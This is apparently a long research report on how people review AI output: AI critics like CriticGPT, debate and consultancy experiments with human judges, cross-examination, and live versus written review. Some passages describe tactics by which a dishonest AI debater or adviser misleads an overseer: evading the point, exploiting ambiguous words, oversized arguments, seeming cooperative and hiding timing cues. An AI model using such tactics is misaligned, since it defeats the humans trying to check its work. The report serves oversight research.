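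People who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided people. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so bugs it overlooked may have been likely to go unreported. The paper's main results do not compare how long people took with and without help, so they do not show whether CriticGPT made reviews faster.

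CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". A second person who read its critiques found a serious problem in 24% of the answers it criticised. Without critiques, second raters found similarly serious problems in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. If it had picked out half of them, the problems would amount to 12% of all "flawless" answers. CriticGPT would still be useful for choosing which earlier ratings to recheck.

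Whether a critique saves time depends on how long its claims take to check. CriticGPT's standard setting highlighted four passages on average. If each took three minutes to check, a reviewer would need 12 minutes, more than Wen's evaluators had for a whole program. A reviewer who cannot finish has to trust some of the claims, and may reject sound work because the critique reported a bug that does not exist.

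Later studies suggest that the form of the help matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues used an AI fact-checker that was more accurate overall than their human raters, and gave people only the sentences on which it had low confidence. They then compared raters who had no help with raters who saw various parts of its work:

- Search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.
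- Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Raters who had the quotations checked 14.8 sentences an hour in a follow-up round, compared with an average of 14.2 across the ten groups in the main experiment. So the quotations probably didn't slow people down much, although the two rounds had different participants.

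The benefit disappeared when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice. But raters in this last round averaged 13 sentences an hour, about half the original pace, so some of the improvement may have come from taking longer.

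Half the freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The questions brought no significant improvement. Freelancers who received them got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. Specialists had judged that, wherever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one of the questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But often fewer than half the questions were useful in this way, and participants had no easy way of knowing which.

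Extra AI material meant to save reviewers time can also slow them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which code reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. They spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Hiding the fixes behind a click removed the delay. These were patches for the code's author rather than critiques for the reviewer, but reviewers could feel the same duty to check a critique.

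The evidence from 2026 is mostly about use and opinion. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI to review code. Those respondents reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews, but this may be because overloaded people turn to AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, then rated them again after seeing an AI judge's scores and explanations. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but nobody rated the videos twice without the AI, so a second look might account for some of the gain. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. To show that critiques save time, such experiments would also have to give aided and unaided reviewers the same amount of time.

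AI critics may be most useful for checks that people would otherwise skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code, and one admitted to not doing so regularly because it would take too long. But someone still has to confirm what the AI finds, and at least one of the scientists used another AI system, Claude Code, to do it. If the critic supplies a failing test or an exact quotation, a hurried reviewer can confirm the problem faster and doesn't have to judge the critique only by how convincing it sounds.

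## Debates judged by people: time limits and number of rounds

An AI critic can save a reviewer time by pointing to a specific flaw, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the critic is right. In a debate, the reviewer also hears a reply to the critic. Two debaters defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers have since tested it with human judges, giving some 90 seconds and others no time limit.

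### Why an opponent might save time

Suppose an AI system lists 26 numbers below 100 and claims they are all prime. A judge working alone has to test the numbers one by one until one fails. If an opponent points out that 91 is 7 times 13, the judge only has to check one multiplication. The judge can dismiss a false objection, such as the claim that 89 is 7 times 13, just as quickly.

Longer arguments should work the same way. If an argument has 40 steps and each takes three minutes to check, checking all of them takes two hours. An opponent who knows which step is wrong can direct the judge to it, and the judge then needs only three minutes plus the time to read the exchange. The other 39 steps also gain some credibility, because the opponent had reason to attack them and didn't.

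This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. Irving's proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater with a weak case can raise objections that take a long time to dismiss, using up the time the judge was supposed to save.

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of what training on human approval might produce. The judge can question the adviser, but nobody else points out what the adviser has left out.

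### Ninety seconds and five minutes

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a very short form of debate using stories and questions from QuALITY. They hired 14 writers to argue for the right answer or a wrong one in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge picked their answer, right or wrong.

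The judges were 194 online workers. They could study the question for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the story and another 30 seconds to choose between the two answers. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments.

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no improvement. Quotations also helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, and adding the AI's reasoning brought no clear further benefit.

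More time didn't seem to help either. Most judges answered before the 90-second limit, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. In a pilot, changing the limit from 60 to 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference, and judges did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

These results are weak evidence about patient judges, though. A 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so everyone in the pilot was hurried. Many judges may also have skipped the arguments. Two full-length arguments take about 40 seconds to read at that speed, but the median time was only 3 seconds longer with the arguments than without them (57 seconds versus 54).

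The format also left out replies, which are supposed to save time by pointing out flaws in the other side's case. Each writer argued without seeing that case. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added replies by having new writers attack the existing arguments, again with quotations. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the replies, with up to five minutes for each.

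Five minutes was probably enough. In the pilot, these judges had no time limit for reading the debate, and typically spent 73 seconds on the arguments, 56 seconds on the replies and then about two minutes with the story. They still did no better with a debate than without one. With a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, they were right 72% of the time after reading both rounds and 75% of the time when they saw only quotations. They also gave more wrong answers with the debate (21% against 17.5%). With a stronger incentive to abstain, the gap in wrong answers disappeared. None of the differences between having and not having arguments was significant.

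Neither a few more minutes nor a second round made this kind of debate helpful to the judges. Perhaps it could add little because they already had the most useful quotations and could search the story themselves.

### Seven minutes to an hour

Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them question the AI. In an experiment separate from their study of online research, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions, spending about seven minutes on each. They discussed each question with an OpenAI model whose own answer was right three times out of four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

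People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more over the conversation. They would have done about as well by accepting the AI's answer every time. However, they moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and were significantly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it matters for oversight because a reviewer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

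In 2019, a team at OpenAI had set a more demanding target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. The debates were about short but confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The early debates were free-form exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour and could question the debaters.

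An hour wasn't enough because the debater with the wrong answer could keep avoiding the point. This debater might claim that a question was unclear, ask a different one, or use individually true claims to frame the problem misleadingly. Both sides ended up repeating their best points instead of narrowing the disagreement to something the judge could check.

In response, the team changed the format so that both debaters state their answers and supporting claims at the same time and then object to each other's claims. The next round covers just one of the disputed claims, and the process repeats until the judge has a single narrow dispute to decide. The team also added a form of cross-examination. It thought the changes helped, but it kept finding ways for the wrong side to win. For example, a debater could make an argument so large that the opponent couldn't find the error in it, despite knowing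 there was one. The judge would then have to check the whole argument.

### No clock, but a charge for each round

Michael and colleagues removed the time limit and let judges decide how many rounds they needed. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges in written debates on hard QuALITY questions. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. In each round, each debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge then gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

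Judges competed on a leaderboard, where their score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is 80% sure, and whose confidence is justified, expects a score of −0.72 from stopping. If one more round would leave the judge 90% sure of either answer, the expected score rises by 0.25 to −0.47, before subtracting the 0.05 penalty for continuing. Another round could be worthwhile until the judge is about 99.5% sure, when even complete certainty would add less than 0.05.

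Michael and colleagues ran the same procedure with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, but kept human judges:

| | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Text from debaters or adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | about 3,600 characters |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | about 4,000 characters |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | about 4,500 characters |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | about 3,900 characters |

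With human experts, debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04) and took about a third fewer rounds. But the debaters used more of their allowance in each round, so judges had only about 11% less text to read than in consultancy, estimated by multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round.

The opposing debater seems to have helped mainly by bringing out evidence. Human advisers in consultancies quoted more of the story than debaters did, but those arguing for the wrong answer still fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge got the answer wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Overall, the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% probability at the start and stopping there.

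GPT-4's debates showed no such advantage. The model repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so it was easy to catch as an adviser. An opponent may matter more when the adviser is good at deceiving people.

The comparison between human debate and consultancy was not a fully randomised experiment. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy procedure only in June, and the group of participants changed over that time. They checked their results with partial controls, but differences in who judged and when could still explain some of the ten-point gap. Judges also varied a lot in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged.

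### Stopping too early

In 25% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's new reasoning.

The reported percentages imply 24 mistaken debates out of 154, so early stopping affected only about eight. If another round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because some of the judges would have stuck with the wrong answer. The figures also don't include how often judges stopped after one round and were right, so we can't use them to estimate the risk of stopping there.

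Overconfidence is a likely cause. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who wrongly feels certain will see no reason to request another round, even when the penalty for it is small. Removing the time limit doesn't help if the judge doesn't use the extra time. In the drift-diffusion model, this judge has set the boundaries too close together.

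Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after they change their minds. They also suggest rewarding correct answers more heavily. An extra round gives the judge something new to read, unlike the forced waits in Isler and Yilmaz's puzzles, which didn't help.

### Short debates between newer models

In two experiments published in October 2026, people read finished debates between AI systems and couldn't ask for more rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a debate can correct what people already believe. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. One pair concerned whether the US had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. Participants then read a debate between two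 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so the debate takes less than two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028). It fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among the 80 who questioned a single AI adviser instead. In the debate group, about 35% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 11% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it. In the adviser group, the two rates were almost equal, at 41% and 44%. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing again would have improved its accuracy a little, but guessing doesn't explain the gap between its two switching rates.

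Debate moved people toward the right answer but did not make them reliable. At the end, 53 of the 92 people (57.6%) were right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges benefit from talking to one another. Small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate looked more promising, with the majority answer right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. If this result holds up, a team with ten spare minutes might do better to have two more people read the debate than to hold a group discussion.

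The other experiment shows how easily a short debate can mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued over who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side had three turns, covering the facts of the case, its arguments and a rebuttal. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later turns to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using extra length, jargon, faulty logic or repeated appeals to the opening facts.

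The 369 judges had to read the turns in order, and a countdown kept them from clicking straight through. The countdown was set for a reading speed of 600 words a minute and totaled 61 to 83 seconds per debate. At 250 words a minute, reading a debate would take roughly two and a half to three and a half minutes. Liu and colleagues excluded 29 people whose pace exceeded 400 words a minute.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers preregistered this hypothesis but specified the reading-speed limit only later. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect.

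More worryingly, the judges were right only about half the time overall, no better than guessing, even in debates that nobody had manipulated. Each debate gave them two and a half minutes of orderly argument and rebuttal. The task was hard by design, because the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had suspected most.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may be due to the stories rather than the speaking order. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. Running each story in both orders would show whether speaking order matters.

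Judges' confidence did not reliably show which verdicts needed a longer review. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Sending only low-confidence verdicts for slow review would have worked well in the first setting but badly in the second.

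### Minutes, rounds or structure

None of these studies randomly assigned judges of the same full debate to different time limits or numbers of rounds. Any ranking of the effects of time, rounds and structure therefore has to compare experiments that also differed in their questions, judges and debaters.

The time limit seems to matter least, provided judges have enough time to read the exchange. Doubling a one-minute limit had no effect, debate brought no benefit when judges had a comfortable five minutes, and the free-form physics debates failed even with an hour. A tight limit can still do harm. The average human debate in the study by Michael and colleagues contained about 600 words from the debaters, or nearly two and a half minutes of reading, so a judge with 90 seconds could not have finished it. A sensible time limit would depend on the length of the debate and leave time to think.

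The number of rounds matters more than the time limit, but only if an extra round answers the judge's remaining doubt. A judge who can ask for another round is more likely to get one that does. The fixed second round in the follow-up by Parrish and colleagues made no difference, while some judges who could have asked for a second round made mistakes without one.

The most important factor is probably whether a debate's structure puts the decisive evidence in front of the judge. The detective debates show that alternating turns are not enough to do this. In one of those stories, the decisive evidence was marks that high heels had left in a carpet. Among judges of that story who explained their verdicts in writing, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. The story's difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since they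 all judged the same case, but the more careful readers may have been the ones who noticed the marks.

This also helps explain why debate beat consultancy for Michael and colleagues but added nothing for Parrish and colleagues. Michael's judges could not see the story and depended on an opponent to reveal what a dishonest expert was hiding, while Parrish's judges already had the quotations. Debate is therefore likely to help a company most when its reviewers can't inspect the evidence themselves. When they can, showing them the relevant passages might work better.

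When a debate is worth holding, requiring a second round looks like a quick precaution. A typical round in the human debates takes just under a minute to read, so if AI debaters can write their replies in seconds, the requirement would add about a minute to a review that would otherwise stop after one round.

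## Live exchange and written record

The judges in these debates read text, but people also question AI systems aloud, as when an engineer asks a voice assistant why an agent wants to delete a database. If that exchange is put in writing, the reviewer has more time to think and can reread what the system said, but may lose the chance to ask questions and can no longer hear a voice or notice a hesitation.

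These changes can occur separately. Two colleagues can question each other by email for a week, while someone playing back a recorded call can listen twice but can't ask anything. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, participants could log in at any time to take their turns, although the researchers also set aside hours when most participants worked at the same time. Judges could question the debaters in every round, take as long as they liked and reread everything, but they never heard the debaters speak. A comparison of "live" and "written" review is therefore hard to interpret unless it shows which of the four things changed.

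### Reading a finished debate or questioning the debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared human judges who could ask questions during a debate with judges who could not, and kept almost everything else the same. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated hard QuALITY questions for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. The judges could not see the story each question was about. Some read the finished debate, while others received it one round at a time and could write a question or comment before each new round. Both groups read text and could reread it.

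Judges were right about 88% of the time in both debate formats. The test had 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgments, split about equally between the two debate formats and two versions of consultancy, so roughly 240 judgments came from each debate format. With samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about six percentage points either way, and somewhat more because the same people judged repeatedly. Asking questions could therefore still help or hurt accuracy a little.

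Across the whole project, judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. That average covers every format, so it doesn't show how much longer questioning took. But the AI debaters needed 30 to 60 seconds to write each new round, so judges who asked questions spent one to two extra minutes waiting.

Questions didn't help, even though a judge can use them to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Only 5% involved a debater who failed to address a judge's question, although the debates counted include finished ones, where nobody could ask any. Questions may not have led to better quotations because a judge who hasn't read the story may not know that any exist.

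The debaters also had no extra words for their answers, so replying to the judge left less room for the rest of the argument. Both sides had instructions to answer in whatever way best supported their case, so a question also gave the wrong side a chance to strengthen its case. Questions lowered accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo asked them and AI models judged.

Judges' questions should matter more in consultancy than in debate, because no opponent will reveal what the adviser is hiding. Khan and colleagues compared judges who questioned the adviser themselves with judges who read a finished conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Across both groups, failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser contributed to 74% of mistakes. Judges seem to have gained little from asking their own questions, at least when neither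 they nor GPT-4-Turbo knew what to look for.

An early trial by Michael and colleagues suggests, by contrast, that letting judges ask questions helps. The judge could not speak, and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody addressed, and the debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their case. Khan and colleagues avoided early endings by fixing the number of rounds. The problems in the trial by Michael and colleagues may therefore show the danger of letting debaters decide when to stop, rather than the value of questions.

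People can also learn to ask better questions. Michael's participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and developed several techniques for questioning a lone adviser:

- Ask the adviser to extend a particular quotation, giving its line number.
- Ask for evidence against the other answer, because a dishonest adviser can easily claim that there is no evidence for it.
- Describe how the other answer might be true and ask the adviser to disprove it.

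All of these work by email as well as in a meeting. The first depends on having a written record to point to.

A review process could combine the two formats by having every judge read first and letting only those who are still unsure ask questions. In Khan's finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident in about 65% of cases, and were right in 94% of those. By implication, they were right in only about 77% of the rest, where further questions would have the most room to help. But judges were highly confident in about a third of all their mistakes, and this scheme would not catch those.

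Several people can also judge a finished debate at the same time. Combining up to six judgments on a question, weighted by confidence, raised the accuracy of Khan's debate judges from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, each judge saw a newly generated debate, so some of the gain may have come from having several debates rather than several judges.

### Cross-examination outside the judge's view

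A judge can benefit from the answers to questions that someone else asks. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates developed a method called cross-examination, in which one debater questions separate copies of its opponent and shows the judge only the useful replies.

The team wanted to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. Suppose a debater claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the opponent attacks either count, the debater can say that "between" includes both endpoints, which makes both counts correct. If the opponent attacks the addition for counting 5 twice, the debater can say that the second range starts just above 5. A judge can follow the switch in this example, but might miss it in an argument about unfamiliar physics.

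In cross-examination, the opponent asks a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it excludes 5, the opponent attacks the second count, because 7 is the only prime left. If it includes 5, the opponent attacks the addition. If copies give different answers, the opponent can quote both. The judge reads a line or two and spends no time on the questioning.

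In theory, cross-examination may also let the judge settle harder problems. In an idealised mathematical version of debate without it, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which is thought to be larger and includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Earlier copies of a debater in effect commit it to one version of a very long argument, so the opponent can pick out the small part that fails.

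The practical evidence is much weaker. The team thought cross-examination helped in several examples, but that is not a measurement of judges' accuracy with and without it. Cross-examination could also make an honest debater look evasive, because two honest copies might give different answers to a sufficiently obscure question. A dishonest debater might refuse to commit to anything, although the opponent could then quote the refusal if the debater later relied on the disputed claim.

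Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed substitutes. One was to return to an earlier round and replay the debate whenever a debater gave an answer the opponent had not expected. Another, which the team had not tested, was to use teams of two and keep one partner out of the room. Copying an AI system is much easier. Before an agent's deletion request reaches an engineer, software could ask several copies of the agent, taken from an earlier point in the task, which database it means by "the test database". The engineer would see their answers beside the identifier in the request. AI models' answers can vary by chance, so a single mismatch would be a reason to check rather than proof of deception.

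### Response time as a clue

Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so they hid each speech from the judge until both debaters had finished.

Without this precaution, judges could have picked the right answer by noticing which debater finished first. If the honest debater finished first 70% of the time, a judge who always picked the faster debater would be right 70% of the time without reading the arguments, and the experiment would overstate how useful debate is.

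Response delays would probably not remain a useful clue for reviewers. A debater can wait before every speech, and if judges distrusted delays, a model trained on human approval could learn to keep its timing uniform. An AI system's response time also depends on how much it writes and how busy the computers are. An organisation that does want to study response times doesn't need a live conversation, because a written system can timestamp every message.

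Text also contains misleading signs of honesty. Of the human debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues attributed 13% (only about three debates) to the judge's attention to superficial behaviour and 8% (about two) to rhetoric and style. Participants warned one another not to trust a debater just for engaging with their questions, because a dishonest one can benefit from appearing cooperative. This suggests that asking questions carries a risk, since a helpful-sounding reply can win trust without supplying any evidence.

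### Software inspections with and without meetings

Software engineers have compared synchronous and asynchronous review more directly. In a traditional inspection, several people read a program or design on their own and then meet to pool the faults they found. The meeting makes everyone work at the group's pace, but it lets them question one another.

In 1993 Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories challenged the practice of holding a meeting for every inspection in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* Votta found that meetings were less useful than managers and developers believed, and that they took more working time and caused more delay than they realised. Votta recommended inviting fewer people, or replacing the full meeting with conversations between two or three people, phone calls, email or written notes.

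In *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections* (1997), Perpich and colleagues described a tool they had built for a large software project. It let inspectors in different places record comments on an internal website whenever they were free. Comparing the results with past records, the researchers concluded that this method was at least as effective at finding defects as holding a meeting, and cheaper. The inspections were not randomly assigned, so differences between the projects or the people could have affected the result. The researchers had hoped to run controlled experiments, but staff adopted the tool so readily that this was no longer possible.

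*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports a controlled experiment in which 24 groups of three students reviewed programs, either together in a meeting or separately. Reviewers in meetings did not find significantly more defects, and they took more hours of work, but people who reviewed separately raised more false alarms.

The reviewers could reread the code in both arrangements, so rereading doesn't explain the results. Both the pace and the chance to talk differed between the arrangements, and their effects may have partly cancelled out. People working alone could spend longer on a difficult passage, while people in a meeting could ask whether something odd was a mistake. The false alarms fit this explanation, since a colleague can often dismiss a mistaken objection in a sentence.

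If so, team members should look for flaws separately and discuss only the doubtful ones. Suppose four people meet for an hour, and each false alarm would otherwise waste half an hour of a programmer's time. The meeting has to prevent more than eight false alarms before the time saved on them exceeds the four hours spent meeting. A short written reply from the program's author might prevent many of them in less time.

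These studies are closer to a held review of an agent's work than the debate experiments are, because the reviewers had to find the flaws themselves. But the programmers were colleagues who had no reason to hide mistakes. Inspection meetings might be more useful, or more dangerous, if an AI system trained to win approval had written the code.

### Voice, video and text

One argument for live review is that a reviewer can notice when a speaker seems dishonest. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of studies with 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or equipment. Judges were right 54% of the time on average. They accepted 53% of the lies as true and rejected 39% of the truths as lies.

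People detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. This may be partly because they could hear the words, which a transcript also preserves, so the comparison does not show that tone of voice helps. Even if tone does help, people's average accuracy was only 54%, so reviewers have little lie-detecting ability to lose by moving to text. They may have even less with an AI system, because a synthetic voice doesn't have to sound nervous when the system says something false.

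Video might also make a claim more persuasive. Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), using 72 political clips and 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes or intentions.

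The first effect matters more for oversight. An engineer who watches a recording of a program passing its tests may be more willing to believe that it passed than one who reads the same claim. That helps only if the recording is genuine and complete. The comparison also changed people's control over pace, not just the medium, because they can read a transcript at their own speed and reread a sentence, while a video's pace is set for them.

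*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that AI models often changed the beliefs of both the people who debated them and the audience, so taking part in a conversation doesn't necessarily protect people from persuasion. People who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. A convincingly human voice might therefore make reviewers less careful if it led them to forget that they were listening to an AI. To test that, researchers would have to change only the voice.

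### An experiment that would separate the four changes

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned the same AI debate to live and written judging. Khan and colleagues came closest by varying which questions each judge saw in each format, but they generated a new debate every time, so nobody judged the same exchange both ways.

A judge's questions change the debate, so two people can't each question the debaters and still judge the same one. Researchers could get around this by recording one judge's live session and showing it to others. Each debate would produce five conditions:

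| Condition | Can ask questions | Can reread | Time | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live questioning | Yes | No | Set by the debate | Text |
| Replay | No | No | Same as live | Text |
| Replay with scrolling | No | Yes | Same as live | Text |
| Written record | No | Yes | No limit | Text |
| Spoken replay | No | No | Same as live | Synthetic voice |

Comparing live questioning with the replay would show what judges gain from asking their own questions instead of reading someone else's. Letting judges scroll back would show how much rereading helps, and removing the time limit would show how much extra time helps. The spoken replay would use the same words at the same speed as the text replay, so any difference between the two would come from the medium.

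In every debate, one answer would be the AI system's proposal, which would be wrong in half of the debates. The researchers could then count misses, where a judge accepts a wrong proposal, separately from false alarms, where a judge rejects a correct one. They should also record how long each judge takes, because a judge with no time limit may still decide within a minute.

The experiment would need about 325 independent judgments in each condition, or 1,625 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88%. At nine minutes each, that is about 240 hours of judging, less than a quarter of what Khan and colleagues used. Detecting a rise from 83% to 88% would take about 770 judgments per condition and nearly 600 hours.

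## Professional review under quotas, deadlines and legal duties

Unlike most participants in the timed experiments, working experts face real consequences for their mistakes. Their employers sometimes change how much time they get for reasons unrelated to any particular case, and researchers can treat these changes as natural experiments. The largest natural experiment on review time involves US patent examiners, who get less time per application each time they are promoted.

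### Fewer hours for each patent

A patent examiner decides, among other things, whether an invention is new and not obvious. This is held review, because there is no patent until the examiner allows it. An examiner spends only 19 hours on the average application, which covers reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. The review can therefore be hurried even though applicants may wait several years for a final decision.

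The Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each step up the pay scale cuts their hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million decisions and compared each examiner's record at different grades:

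| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
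| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Patent examiners had about half as much time by the top grade, and granted 10 to 19 percentage points more of their applications. The overall grant rate was 68%. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners probably weren't just getting better inventions.

Hurry led to more grants, rather than more mistakes of both kinds, because the law presumes that an applicant deserves a patent. An examiner has to justify a rejection but can allow an application with almost no explanation, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent. Rejections for obviousness fell the most after promotions, and they take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which suggests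 that they were searching less.

Frakes and Wasserman judged whether the extra patents were weak by looking at 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there spend more on each application and apply broadly similar standards. Patents granted by examiners at the top grade were seven percentage points less likely to win approval from both offices than those granted by examiners at GS-7.

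The seven-point drop is an average across all of an examiner's patents, most of which would have been granted anyway, so it can understate how weak the extra patents are. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and 70 at GS-14, while the share of those patents accepted by both foreign offices falls from 50% to 43%. Both offices accept about 30 patents in either case, so they accept hardly any of the ten extra ones. These figures are close to the study's estimates, but the calculation is rough, and a foreign refusal doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

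Promotions bring higher pay, less supervision and less time per application, and any of these might make an examiner more lenient. Pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates eventually fell as they stayed in it. Supervision is harder to rule out. Grant rates rose even after the earlier promotions, and examiners gain formal authority to sign decisions alone only in the last two, but supervisors may informally relax their checks sooner. However, grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down, so supervisors would also have had to tighten their checks again after each one. Frakes and Wasserman think it more likely that the rates drifted down because examiners gradually learned to manage with less time.

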